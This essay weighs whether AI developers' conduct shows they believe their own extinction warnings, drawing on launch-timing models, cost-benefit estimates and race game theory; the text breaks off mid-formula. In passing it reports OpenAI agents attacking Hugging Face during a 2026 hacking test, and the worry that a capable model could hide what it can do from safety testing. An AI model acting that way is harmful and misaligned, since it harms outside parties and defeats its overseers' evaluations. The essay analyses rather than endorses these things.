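# Do AI developers act as if they believed their own warnings? The argument from personal risk

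## The argument from personal risk and its hidden premises

The people who run the leading artificial intelligence companies have said for years that the technology they are building might kill everyone, yet they keep building it. If the warnings are right, they are risking their own lives too, unlike most makers of dangerous goods. A tobacco executive, for example, can sell cigarettes without smoking any. Some observers conclude that the AI executives do not believe what they say. Others find the personal risk reassuring, since people who fear for their own lives ought to be careful.

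Frontier developers are the firms that train the most capable general AI models of their time. According to Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said on the record that AI could lead to human extinction, and Elon Musk, who runs a fourth developer, xAI, has warned of it for over a decade. Most of the fear concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task.

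The puzzle reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the AI laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Hubinger leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, which works on giving AI systems the goals their makers intend. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, states the puzzle briefly: "If everyone dies, they die too." In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) asked why anyone would make something they thought had a 25% chance, or even a 5% chance, of wiping out their own species,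 and said it sounded like "a pretty stupid thing to do".

Figures like these, known in the field as p(doom), are personal estimates of the chance that AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. They aren't measured from past cases, as an airline's engine failure rate is. Axios explains that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent, while outsiders hear it as they would a safety engineer's report of a fault. The figures also combine several outcomes, from terrorists with AI-designed weapons to systems that escape control, and a person could live through some of them. So someone's estimate of their own chance of dying may be much lower than their p(doom).

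### One premise, three arguments

The personal-risk argument starts from the idea that developers who expect dangerous AI soon have a selfish reason to be careful, because they would die with everyone else. People use this idea in three different ways.

Sceptics reverse the argument, reasoning that because the developers are not careful, they cannot expect what they claim to expect. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said of Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei: "He is a doomer, but he keeps working on 'AGI'" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in every area). According to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*, LeCun thinks Amodei is either dishonest or corrupt, or thinks so highly of himself that he trusts nobody else with the technology. Amodei could believe his own warnings under the second explanation,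 so LeCun stops short of the full sceptical conclusion. Romero (2025), in *Inside the AI Industry's Plot to Kill AGI*, goes further and claims that most heads of the big technology companies never believed in AGI and professed it for money, though he gives his account only a 75–80% chance of being right and admits that his only evidence is "breadcrumbs". Salon's *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine* (2026) also identifies a financial motive, arguing that talk of world-ending machines makes the product look impressive and attracts investors.

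Replies to this vary in strength. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca), the researcher Krueger pointed out that worries about extinction are decades older than OpenAI or Anthropic, and described the chief executives as scared people who want something to defuse the race. The age of the worry shows that the companies did not invent it, but not that any particular executive holds it. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, finds it untenable that the leaders are unaware of the risk, given how often they have spoken about it. But the sceptic's complaint is that such statements prove nothing, so this reply only works on someone who already trusts them. The danger also doesn't depend on whether the executives are sincere. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase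 status* argues at some length that they could be exaggerating for profit about a technology that is in fact lethal.

The reassuring argument is that nobody wants to die, so people will hold back if AI turns out to be dangerous. LeCun has made this argument too. *Can Humanity Survive AI* quotes him as saying "If it's dangerous, we won't build it" in a public debate with Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field. His two positions are consistent enough. If he is sure that nobody would build something they thought was deadly, he will naturally suspect that people who build AI while calling it deadly don't believe their own warnings.

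The dialogue *People will try to make ASI* (artificial superintelligence) sets out a longer version of the argument in order to rebut it. In this version, AI would need frightening capabilities before it could take over, and small catastrophes would come before large ones. Since no one wants to die, people would then coordinate and stop. The author doubts each step. Companies have strong business reasons to find evidence of danger unconvincing, people get used to each new capability, and an alarming result can persuade each side that it should get there first. A company that has spent a fortune on a model may respond to a failed safety test by training until the model passes, which might mean only that the model has learned to pass without being safe. Developers could therefore want to live and still fail to hold back at the right time.

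Other writers say what developers ought to do if they believe their own warnings, without claiming to know what they believe or will do. *If Anyone Builds It* remarks that someone who expected horror whether China or America won the race would at least raise the idea of an international treaty. Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* presses Anthropic's leaders to explain why an explosion of machine intelligence would be any safer if it started with them. Much of this writing makes a moral case that has little to do with self-interest. Häggström's case rests on the eight billion people whose lives are at stake and whose permission nobody has sought. The personal-risk argument relies only on the danger to the developer, so it can lead to a different conclusion. Someone who cared about nobody else, and hoped that AI would greatly lengthen their life, might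 gamble with everyone's survival and still be acting sensibly in their own interest.

Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argues instead that sincere belief makes the laboratories less careful, because people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race worry less about the damage they do along the way. His example is the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a hacking test in the summer of 2026. His evidence is mostly conversations with people connected to the companies, and he acknowledges that OpenAI's interest in a stock-market listing may also have played a part. Still, if he is even partly right, developers could be acting carelessly because they believe their own warnings.

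### Risky and reckless

The sceptical argument works only if deployment is reckless, which is a stronger claim than "very risky", though the two are easy to confuse. Deployment is reckless when a developer builds or releases a system and leaves out precautions whose benefits, by its own estimates, outweigh their drawbacks. Because the argument is about self-interest, only the benefits and drawbacks to the developer count.

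Häggström imagines a taxi driver who, held up by an opening drawbridge, offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. For a driver with forty years left to live, that risk means losing nearly five months of life on average, whereas waiting means losing five minutes, so the jump is reckless. Häggström does not object to a milder manoeuvre with a fatal risk of 10⁻³⁰, since crossing any street is more dangerous.

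However, recklessness depends on whether someone skips reasonable precautions, not only on the size of the risk. A driver who takes an icy mountain road because it is the only way to get an injured child to hospital runs a large risk, but is not reckless if they fasten their seat belt and turn on their headlights. The same driver going to the cinema on a dry road without a seat belt runs a far smaller risk but is reckless, because fastening the belt takes two seconds. Similarly, a developer who puts the danger at 25% and carries on may be taking an appalling risk without being reckless, if no precaution worth taking would reduce it. A developer who puts it at 1% is reckless if another month of testing would halve the figure and they could easily spare the month.

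Risks that look tolerable one at a time can also add up. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction at which a person would still let AI development continue, and gave his own as 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a number to each release separately. If every release from every company carried an independent 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than survival after 35 releases.

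Outsiders rarely see what a developer privately thinks a precaution is worth. The nearest public substitute is a safety framework, a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards, or a halt. The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, committed the company to testing its models in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. Each area got a grade from Low to Critical, and the worst became the model's overall grade, which determined what OpenAI could do with the model. A company that skips a safeguard in its own framework contradicts its earlier judgement that the safeguard was worth having. Compliance proves less, because the framework may be weak, and Häggström thinks that the testing behind such frameworks fails in principle against a model clever enough to hide what it can do.

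### The sceptical argument step by step

Written out in full, the sceptical argument needs more than its makers usually state:

1. The developer expects superintelligence soon.
2. The developer thinks it dangerous, with a real chance of killing them.
3. The developer thinks that their own conduct changes the danger.
4. The developer values the extra chance of survival above what they gain by pressing on.
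5. The developer acts on their own estimates.
6. Anyone of whom 1 to 5 are true takes the precautions that are worth more to them than they cost.
7. The developer leaves out precautions that would be worth more than they cost if 1 to 4 were true.
8. Therefore at least one of 1 to 5 is false of this developer.

Sceptics tend to cite the developer's expectation that AI will arrive soon, the danger it poses and the developer's careless conduct, and then conclude that the developer cannot really expect AI soon or fear it. The argument supports only the weaker conclusion in step 8. The conflict between the beliefs and the conduct can be resolved in five ways, and in three of them the developer still believes that dangerous AI will arrive soon.

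An outsider can observe, at best, conduct that looks reckless given what the developer says. If any of the first four premises is false, the missing precautions were never worthwhile for that developer, who was therefore not reckless by their own standards, though perhaps still wrong to endanger everybody else. The developer is reckless in the strict sense only if the fifth premise alone is false.

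The argument depends partly on when developers expect the danger to arrive. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described current systems as "nowhere near" human-level AGI, while executives at OpenAI and Anthropic said theirs were about to rival human intelligence. Someone who holds Hassabis's stated view of today's systems can release the next model without fearing for their life, whatever they expect of superintelligence when it comes.

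Of the argument's premises, observers most often forget to check the one about danger. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, and someone can believe it is close without believing it will hurt anyone. Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, told his shareholders in 2024 that he was "born to realize ASI" (artificial superintelligence). SoftBank later committed $40 billion to OpenAI and sold its entire $5.8 billion stake in the chipmaker Nvidia to help pay for it. A former SoftBank executive quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* calls Son "evangelical about his faith in a benign AI". An optimist who expects benign superintelligence in two years has no selfish reason to stop. If he hopes it will cure his diseases, he has a selfish reason to hurry, and his haste is some evidence that he means what he says.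 A developer who forecasts superintelligence by 2028 and keeps building it therefore gives no reason to doubt his sincerity unless he also assigns a high probability to catastrophe.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, uses the personal-risk argument charitably. He writes that people who dismiss the danger may well want money and power, but they have "far more interest in remaining alive", so their dismissal is probably sincere. That seems right to the extent that their words and conduct agree. Amodei's appear not to, which makes it much harder to infer what he believes.

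A researcher at OpenAI might think that AI will probably kill everyone, but also that OpenAI would build it without them, and that Google would if OpenAI didn't. Resigning would then make this researcher no safer, and they would lose a six- or seven-figure salary. *If Anyone Builds It* sketches this case and quotes Musk, who said that AI was happening whether he took part or not and that he would "rather be a participant". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, gave a similar reason for the country not to pause: "the Chinese won't pause". The excuse suits a junior employee better than a chief executive, who decides how long the company tests a model and when to release it.

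Some people value other things above survival, or say they do. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), has imagined AI killing everyone and asked whether it would be "so bad" for humans not to be the final form of intelligent life. Someone who sincerely thinks it would not be can hold a high p(doom) and work on superintelligence without inconsistency. But Sutton was talking about the species, and a person who accepts humanity's replacement in the abstract may still not want to die in 2030.

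People can also fail to act on what they believe, as when a smoker knows the lung cancer figures and still smokes. *If Anyone Builds It* offers a similar guess about some AI executives, that they accept the argument in the abstract but have never pictured themselves, their friends and their friends' children dead. The guess is informed by conversations with many AI executives before they started their companies.

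Whether such an executive believes in the danger depends on what "believe" means. A revealed belief is one that an observer infers from what someone does instead of what they say. If all belief is revealed belief, the executive does not believe in the danger, and the fifth premise is true by definition. But then "they don't believe it" only redescribes the executive's conduct and does not accuse them of lying. To show that the executive is insincere, a critic would have to show that they privately put the danger well below the figure they give in public. Careless conduct cannot establish this, because a fatalist, a gambler or a smoker would behave in the same way.

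A fatalist who wants to live should welcome an offer of restraint that binds everyone, while a person who privately thinks the technology safe should find it a nuisance, so their responses might distinguish them. Smith observes that Amodei and Musk, who voice the greater fear, have pushed harder for a pause than OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, who thinks the risk lower. One would expect this from sincere people who feel trapped, but insincere people could easily do the same, because asking for a pause they do not expect to get requires them to give up very little.

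## Decision models of a single self-interested developer

Suppose a developer cares only about how long and how well they live, and no rival can launch superintelligence first. They still have to decide whether to launch it, how long to wait and which precautions to take in the meantime. Because they have no other goals, a few lines of algebra are enough to settle these questions, although most of the inputs are guesses.

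The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) works through the algebra in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, because everyone alive today will die of something before long, and a superintelligence might cure disease and ageing. He adds up the interests of everyone now living but counts only the length and quality of each person's own life, so his formulas also work for one selfish person if you replace the world averages with that person's figures.

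### Now or never

In Bostrom's simplest model, the only options are to launch immediately and never to launch. He assumes that without superintelligence people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. With it, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07% a year, and someone who faced that rate indefinitely would live for about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability p of killing everyone at once, it lengthens the average life when

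(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any p below about 97%.

The general formula allows for a change in the quality of life as well. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying before the launch and m₁ the yearly chance after a successful one, and let q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after. Launching then beats never launching if

p < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

If the yearly risk of death is constant, life expectancy is one divided by that risk. Yearly risks of 1/40 and 1/1,400, with no change in quality of life, give the 97% again.

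This figure depends heavily on its assumptions. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, perhaps because ageing proved hard to cure, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The threshold also falls if people care less about distant years than about near ones. Bostrom's middle assumption is that they discount the future by 3% a year. He uses discounting to study when to launch, but it can be included in the now-or-never formula by adding 3 percentage points to both death rates. The threshold is then about 44%, because the 1,400 years count for only about 33 years in today's terms and the 40 years for 18. With both changes, 60 remaining years and 3% discounting, the threshold is about 15%.

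People also dislike gambling with their lives. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. He allows for this with a formula in which each extra year is worth less than the one before, using a typical estimate from health economics, and this would lower the 44% to about 35%. The correction looks too small, because someone who fitted the formula would refuse the coin toss but accept the same gamble with a 40% chance of death, which is probably more risk than most people would take.

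Even so, most of these thresholds are higher than the 25% risk of extinction that Noah Smith could not imagine anyone accepting. A selfish person who believed the risk was 25% could still expect to live longer by launching superintelligence than by giving it up for good. Developers who build something they think is quite likely to kill everyone are therefore not necessarily insincere. But the now-or-never model leaves out the option of launching later, after making the system safer, and whether launching now is reckless depends on that option.

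### How long to wait

Suppose the developer can delay the launch, and that safety work steadily lowers the risk of catastrophe. Let h be the developer's yearly chance of dying from anything else, and r the yearly rate at which the risk of catastrophe falls. For simplicity, assume also that life after a successful launch would be so long that a few years more or less before it hardly matter. The developer then wants to maximize their chance of both living until the launch and surviving it.

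Another year's wait costs them about h × (1 − p), the chance that they die during a year in which they could have launched and come through. It gains them about r × p, the amount by which the risk falls. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain is bigger than the cost, that is, as long as

p > h / (h + r).

Bostrom credits a minimal model of this kind to Binder, who weighed the background danger of waiting against the one-off danger of a launch.

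If safety work cuts the risk of catastrophe by 10% a year, a developer with a 0.1% yearly chance of dying should wait until that risk falls to about 1%. The threshold is about 4% for a developer with a 0.4% yearly chance of dying, and about 9% for one with a 1% chance.

Bostrom's 40 remaining years imply a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. That is a fair simplification for a whole population, but it exaggerates the danger that waiting poses to a healthy middle-aged person, who may well have 40 years left but faces most of the risk of dying towards the end of them. For a healthy person in their forties in a rich country, 0.4% a year is a reasonable round figure, and probably too high for someone who can afford the best doctors. The threshold for a typical AI executive would therefore be 4% or a little less.

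People in the industry who give a p(doom) of 10% or 25% are well above that. Launching at 10% would be in a developer's own interest only if their yearly chance of dying reached about 1.1%. At 25%, it would have to reach 3.3%, which is normal in old age but not at 45. Someone who puts the danger at 25% and waits one more year reduces it by about 2.5 percentage points and gives up about 0.3 points through the chance of dying in the meantime, so the gain is roughly eight times the loss.

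With a constant 0.4% death rate, a developer who starts from a 25% risk of catastrophe should wait about 18 years, and one who starts from 10% should wait about nine. But adult death rates roughly double every eight years, so the risk worth accepting rises as the developer ages, and the falling risk of catastrophe reaches it sooner. Allowing for this shortens the waits to about ten and five years, which is still much longer than a last round of tests would take.

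### What shortens the wait

Fear of dying before the launch is a fairly weak reason to hurry, and impatience for a better life is a stronger one. Bostrom points out that discounting the future can favor either waiting or hurrying. If superintelligence would only make life longer, someone who discounts the future cares less about the added centuries and should wait longer. If it would also make life much better, every year of waiting delays the improvement, and an impatient person will want it soon.

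The effect is large for a middle-aged person. The table shows the risk of catastrophe at which launching becomes better than waiting. It uses Bostrom's formulas and assumes that the person has a 0.4% chance of dying each year and that this risk of catastrophe falls by 10% a year.

| Life after a successful launch | No discounting | 3% yearly discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years, as good as life now | 3.2% | 2.5% |
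| 1,400 years, twice as good | 3.5% | 14% |
| 1,400 years, ten times as good | 3.8% | 23% |
| Unlimited value | 3.8% | 25% |

A patient developer should wait until the risk falls below 4%, however good the future might be. An impatient one who expects life to become ten times better can launch at 23% without acting against their own interests. A developer can therefore consistently state a risk of 20% and launch early, but only if they think life today is poor compared with what is coming and strongly want the change soon.

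Bostrom argues that the old, the sick, the poor and the miserable have the best selfish reasons to hurry, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. AI executives are mostly healthy and rich, so they do not seem the likeliest people to want to hurry. But he also mentions that people who take part in a successful launch may get an unusual share of the profits and glory, which would give a developer a private reason to hurry.

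Slow safety progress is another reason to launch early. If the risk fell by only 1% a year, the patient developer's threshold would rise from about 4% to about 29%, because waiting would achieve little. Very fast progress also leads to an early launch, since most of the danger is soon gone. The developer waits longest when progress is fast enough to be worth waiting for but slow enough to take decades. A developer who thinks that research on today's systems reveals little about superintelligence therefore has a selfish reason not to wait for that research.

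Bostrom suspects that progress will be uneven. Before a superintelligence exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess how far the results carry over. Once they have one, they can examine it, test it under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to speed up their own work. He therefore expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fairly rapid progress, before the easy problems run out. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause at that point for some months or a few years.

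Bostrom also models a developer who does not know how dangerous the system is and initially considers seven risk levels, from 1% to 99%, equally likely. The developer tests the system again each time safety work has cut the risk by a further fifth, and a system with a 20% risk fails its test 20% of the time. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than set a fixed date. Bostrom stresses that the tests help only if the results can still change the decision. A developer who intends to keep a launch date promised to investors therefore gains little from testing.

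### What a cheap precaution is worth

For the patient person in the table, a month's delay is as bad as adding about 0.03 percentage points to their risk of dying. For the most impatient person, it is as bad as adding about 0.3 points, because it also postpones a life they long for. Even an impatient, selfish developer would therefore benefit from a month of extra testing if it lowered the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9.7%. Many precautions take less than a month, and some cost only money and cause no delay.

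In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones estimates how much spending on prevention would be worthwhile. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average person, more than a year's income per head. Jones combines this value with the size of the risk and how effectively spending reduces it. On cautious assumptions (a 1% risk of extinction, which falls by a ten-thousandth of its level for every 1% increase in spending), he finds that it could be worth spending at least 1.8% of national income on prevention. His baseline calculation gives 15.8%, and the average over many sets of assumptions is above 8%. All these figures count only the selfish interests of people already alive, not the welfare of future generations. In his model, prevention fails to pay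 for itself mainly when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

Jones counts what prevention is worth to everybody, but a selfish developer counts only their own life. If a founder owns 2% of a company that is considering a $100 million precaution, their share of the cost is $2 million. A founder who valued their life at $10 million would pay that only if the precaution cut their risk of death by at least 20 percentage points, whereas a billionaire who would give $1 billion to stay alive should pay it for a cut of 0.2 points. So even a very rich and entirely selfish founder will reject some precautions that are well worth their cost to the world, but would hardly ever have reason to reject one that is quick, cheap and at all effective.

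The hope of a very long life can therefore justify building superintelligence, and in some cases launching it despite a high risk, but it is a much weaker reason to skip a month of tests.

### Bostrom's advice and its critics

Bostrom's practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth": developers should move quickly until they have a system capable of superintelligence, then be ready to slow down before they put it fully into use, when extra time is likely to help most. If he is right, rushing to build a system does not show that a developer disregards their own life, but then releasing it without stopping to examine it is much harder to defend.

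He writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, for several reasons. His models cover only people who are already alive. They also assume that someone can set the launch date, when several companies and governments influence it. A badly run pause might shift the work to less careful developers or become permanent.

Häggström does not think this is enough. In *Full speed ahead!*, he accuses Bostrom of leaving himself a way to disown his conclusions, and is appalled that some versions of the model favour immediate launch at a 95% risk of catastrophe. He objects that Bostrom ignores future generations and never mentions consent. He thinks nobody should launch superintelligence until a solid majority of the world's population has agreed to it. He also fears that Amodei will read Bostrom's paper and feel encouraged.

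These are moral objections, so they do not change what is in a selfish developer's interest. But Häggström also raises a problem for the selfish calculation. He thinks most ordinary people would find it outrageous to accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000, though he offers no survey to support this. If he is right, people are far more cautious about their lives than Bostrom assumes, or they want things that a count of good years leaves out. The same may well be true of developers.

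Readers who commented on the paper online made similar complaints. Several said that people want their children to outlive them and do not want the world to end, and one compared Bostrom's outlook to a sociopath's, willing to kill anyone in the way. Bostrom replied that he was examining one element of a larger moral view and did not endorse it as the whole truth. He also argued that concern for relatives can favor speed as well as caution, since people who want to give their children more time may also want a cure in time for their parents.

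Another reader asked whether it would be right to kill 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would be the same as in Bostrom's original gamble at the 97% threshold, yet almost everyone would call the killing monstrous. Bostrom answered that he had never called a 97% risk acceptable, only shown that below that level a launch lengthens the average life. He added that killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. The two gambles are equivalent for a selfish developer who does not know which group they would fall into. A developer who knew they would survive would risk nothing by supporting the killing, so the personal-risk argument would give them no reason to hold back.

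Some of the readers' objections would change a selfish person's decision. Some readers argued that an AI catastrophe might be worse than death, such as permanent servitude. A developer who feared that would want a lower risk before launching. Others complained that Bostrom gives too little attention to alternative routes to a long life, such as ordinary medical progress or cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope that someone can revive them). He agreed that advances in either would justify waiting longer, but noted that few people sign up for cryonics and that research on ageing has been slow. A rich developer has less reason to be put off cryonics. If they gave it even odds of working, dying during the wait would be half as bad, and the 4% threshold would fall to about 2%.

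### Wealth, growth and impatience

A developer might hope to become richer as well as live longer. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones asks when society should continue with AI that brings rapid economic growth but might cause extinction. According to The Digital Speaker's *AI*, a short second-hand summary, the model implies that people might accept a one-in-three chance of catastrophe for a fiftyfold rise in income. Those numbers correspond to about forty years of 10% growth with a 1% annual risk of extinction.

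The result depends heavily on how quickly extra money loses its value, as Bostrom notes in his survey of earlier models. In a later paper on prevention, Jones assumes that the remaining life of a 40-year-old American is worth about 180 years of average spending, or 4.5 years of spending for each of the 40 years left. Under his baseline assumption about how money loses value, infinite wealth would raise the value of each year only from 4.5 to 5.5. An average American should therefore accept at most an 18% chance of dying in exchange for it, and someone who already spent a hundred times the average should accept at most 0.2%. If money lost its value more slowly, on a logarithmic scale, the average person should accept a risk of up to nearly one half for a fiftyfold rise in income.

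Even if extra money adds little at very high incomes, extra years of life can still matter a great deal, since an added year can be worth as much as a lost one. Jones found that the acceptable risk becomes much larger if AI also reduces mortality. So unless money keeps its appeal at very high incomes, a wealthy developer who takes a large risk out of self-interest must be hoping mainly for a longer life, or for things money cannot buy, such as fame or power.

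Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that a planner who acts for all humanity may prefer never to build transformative AI if the danger cannot be brought to zero. They reach the opposite conclusion only when a person's gain from being richer has no upper limit.

*The Paradox of Doom* (2025), by the same two economists, describes how believing in the danger could make people less careful. It starts from the idea that mortality is a reason for impatience, since there is no point in saving something for a year one will not live to see. Suppose that each year a person has a chance m of dying on their own and humanity has a chance M of dying out. The person's chance of surviving any given year is then (1 − m) × (1 − M). A selfish person should discount the future accordingly, because it makes no difference to them whether they die alone or with everyone else.

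For someone who has a 0.4% yearly chance of dying and sees no risk of extinction, a benefit due in 30 years is worth 89% of its full value. If they come to believe there is also a 2% yearly risk of extinction, the benefit is worth 48%. They should then spend less on anything that takes decades to pay off. Growiec and Prettner conclude that this includes preventing extinction, so the incentive to reduce the danger weakens as the danger grows.

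This gives sceptics another reason to be careful, because an executive who cuts back on long-term safety research might be doing so out of fear. But the paradox has an important exception, which Growiec and Prettner acknowledge. People who believe that a particular measure will reduce the risk of extinction can adopt it and expect to live longer. Their equations treat the extinction risk as something the individual cannot affect, which may be true of an ordinary citizen but is much less true of the head of a frontier developer who is deciding whether to test a model for another month. The paradox therefore applies more to fatalists than to people who think their own precautions make a difference, and more to research that will produce results in 2050 than to safeguards on next month's release.

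### Many beliefs, one act

In these models, a developer's choice depends on how likely they think each outcome is and how much they value it. An observer sees only the choice, and many combinations of beliefs and values lead to the same one, so it is impossible to infer what a developer believed from what they did. Economists call this an identification problem.

Suppose a developer refuses a six-month delay that would have cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth. If they put the risk at 1% and don't discount the future, refusing is sensible, because the delay would make them 0.1 percentage points safer while exposing them to a 0.2% chance of dying of something else. Refusing is also sensible if they put the risk at 10%, discount the future by 3% a year and expect life after superintelligence to be incomparably better than it is now. The delay would then cut the risk by a full percentage point,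 but waiting would be as bad for them as about 1.5 points of added risk. The same refusal is therefore consistent with risk estimates that differ by a factor of ten, so a sceptic can't infer from it alone that the developer thinks AI is fairly safe.

This difficulty arises generally in the standard theory of choice, in which a person multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Doubling the probability of an outcome and halving its value leaves the product unchanged, so the person makes the same choices. Economists can usually get round this by offering bets, on the assumption that $100 is worth the same to someone whichever horse wins. That assumption fails when the value of the prize depends on what happens, which is known as state-dependent utility. Extinction is an extreme example because nobody would be alive to spend the winnings. A bet that pays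 out on extinction is therefore as worthless to a person who is sure that AI will kill everyone as it is to a person who thinks that impossible.

Public spending raises the same problem. The economist Joshua Gans reports that at the conference where Jones presented his work on prevention, Judy Chevalier pointed out how little society spends on protection from asteroids. If that spending reflects people's real priorities, she suggested, a life is worth about $750,000 to them, not $10 million. But spending could also be low because people think an asteroid strike is less likely than astronomers do, or because they have never thought about it.

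An observer can learn more from several choices than from one. If both developers value their lives equally, the impatient one with the 10% estimate should be willing to pay about ten times as much as the patient one with the 1% estimate for a precaution that takes no time, because by their own estimates it removes ten times as much risk. A developer who gave the 10% estimate but refused to pay even a small amount would seem not to believe it, unless they cared unusually little about staying alive or doubted that the precaution would work.

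## Decision models of a race between rivals

A developer with no rivals can wait until superintelligence is safer to launch. Real developers argue that if they waited, someone else would build the same thing. Musk and Bessent, among others, have defended pressing on with this argument. If it is right, a developer that stopped would lose its place in the race without being any safer.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a LessWrong post by the philosophy lecturer Vaughn Papenhausen, quotes two blunt versions of the excuse. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a safety treaty seemed "fanciful", because a country that fell months behind might never catch up. Hunter Ash, who describes himself as about as far from an "AI safetyist" as possible, argued in 2026 that deterrence could not work unless p(doom) was "well north of 50%". He wrote that a country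 can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but that building a superintelligence amounts to firing it, so a side that held back would have nothing to retaliate with.

### Two kinds of arms race

People who use this excuse often describe a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer joint restraint to joint defection. Papenhausen gives the example of building nuclear weapons. Building them lowers a side's payoff by 1, and a side that has them when the other has none takes 2 from the other. Your payoff comes first in each cell.

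| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **You build** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

Building gets you 1 instead of 0 if the rival holds back, and −1 instead of −2 if the rival builds. Both sides therefore build and end up with −1, though each would have got 0 if both had held back. Neither can rely on the other's promise to hold back unless something enforces it, since each side gains by breaking its promise.

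In a stag hunt, by contrast, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and to defect if the other defects. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. The decision to fire nuclear weapons has this form if an attack would weaken the other side's ability to retaliate but not eliminate it.

| | Rival holds fire | Rival fires |
|---|---|---|
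| **You hold fire** | 0, 0 | −5, −2 |
| **You fire** | −2, −5 | −4, −4 |

Neither side gains by attacking a rival who holds fire, because the harm from retaliation outweighs the benefit of the attack. But if the rival is going to fire anyway, a side can limit the damage to itself by firing too. So there are two stable outcomes, one in which both sides fire and one in which neither does. Each side will hold fire as long as it trusts the other to do the same.

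### How dangerous AI must be for restraint to pay

Papenhausen argues that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma when the danger is low and a stag hunt when it is high. In the model, two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence, and the first to succeed determines the outcome for everyone. With probability p the winner loses control of the system, and both sides get the catastrophe payoff D. Otherwise the winner gets W and the loser gets L. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. If neither builds, both get 0.

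When the rival holds back, building is worth (1 − p) × W + p × D. Because D is negative, this is better than 0 only if

p < W / (W + |D|).

The threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad. Ash's 50% threshold is right only for someone who thinks catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good.

The following table shows your payoff at one risk below the 10% threshold and one above it, using W = 1, L = −1 and D = −9.

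| What happens | 5% risk of catastrophe | 20% risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side builds | 0 | 0 |
| Only you build | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| Only the rival builds | −1.40 | −2.60 |

At a 5% risk, a developer wants to build regardless of what its rival does, but at 20% it wants to build only if the rival does. Papenhausen points out that Amodei and Musk have both given figures of 10% or more, so by their own estimates an agreement to stop could hold without enforcement. The hard part would be for each side to check that the other had stopped.

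That may be very hard, particularly near the threshold. At a 20% risk, holding back makes a developer better off by 1.00 if its rival also holds back and worse off by 0.80 if the rival builds. Holding back is therefore the better choice if the developer thinks the rival is at least 44% likely to do the same. At an 11% risk, the developer would need to be 90% sure. So even when the race is a stag hunt, two sensible developers who fear the risk can both end up building as fast as possible.

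The threshold also depends heavily on what winning is worth. Some readers of the post objected that for an individual, superintelligence could be the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. On Bostrom's assumptions about lifespan, the formula gives a threshold of 97%, but like his now-or-never model, it compares building with never building. If instead both sides would pause for five years, safety research would remove the danger in that time, and the developer had a 0.4% chance of dying each year, the developer would lose only 2% of their prospects by waiting. They should then accept the pause if they put the risk of an immediate launch above 2%.

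### If the rival builds anyway

Now suppose that nothing will stop the rival. If you stay out, you will certainly lose the race, and if you join, you have an even chance of winning it. Joining is better if

(1 − p) × (W + L) / 2 + p × D > (1 − p) × L + p × D.

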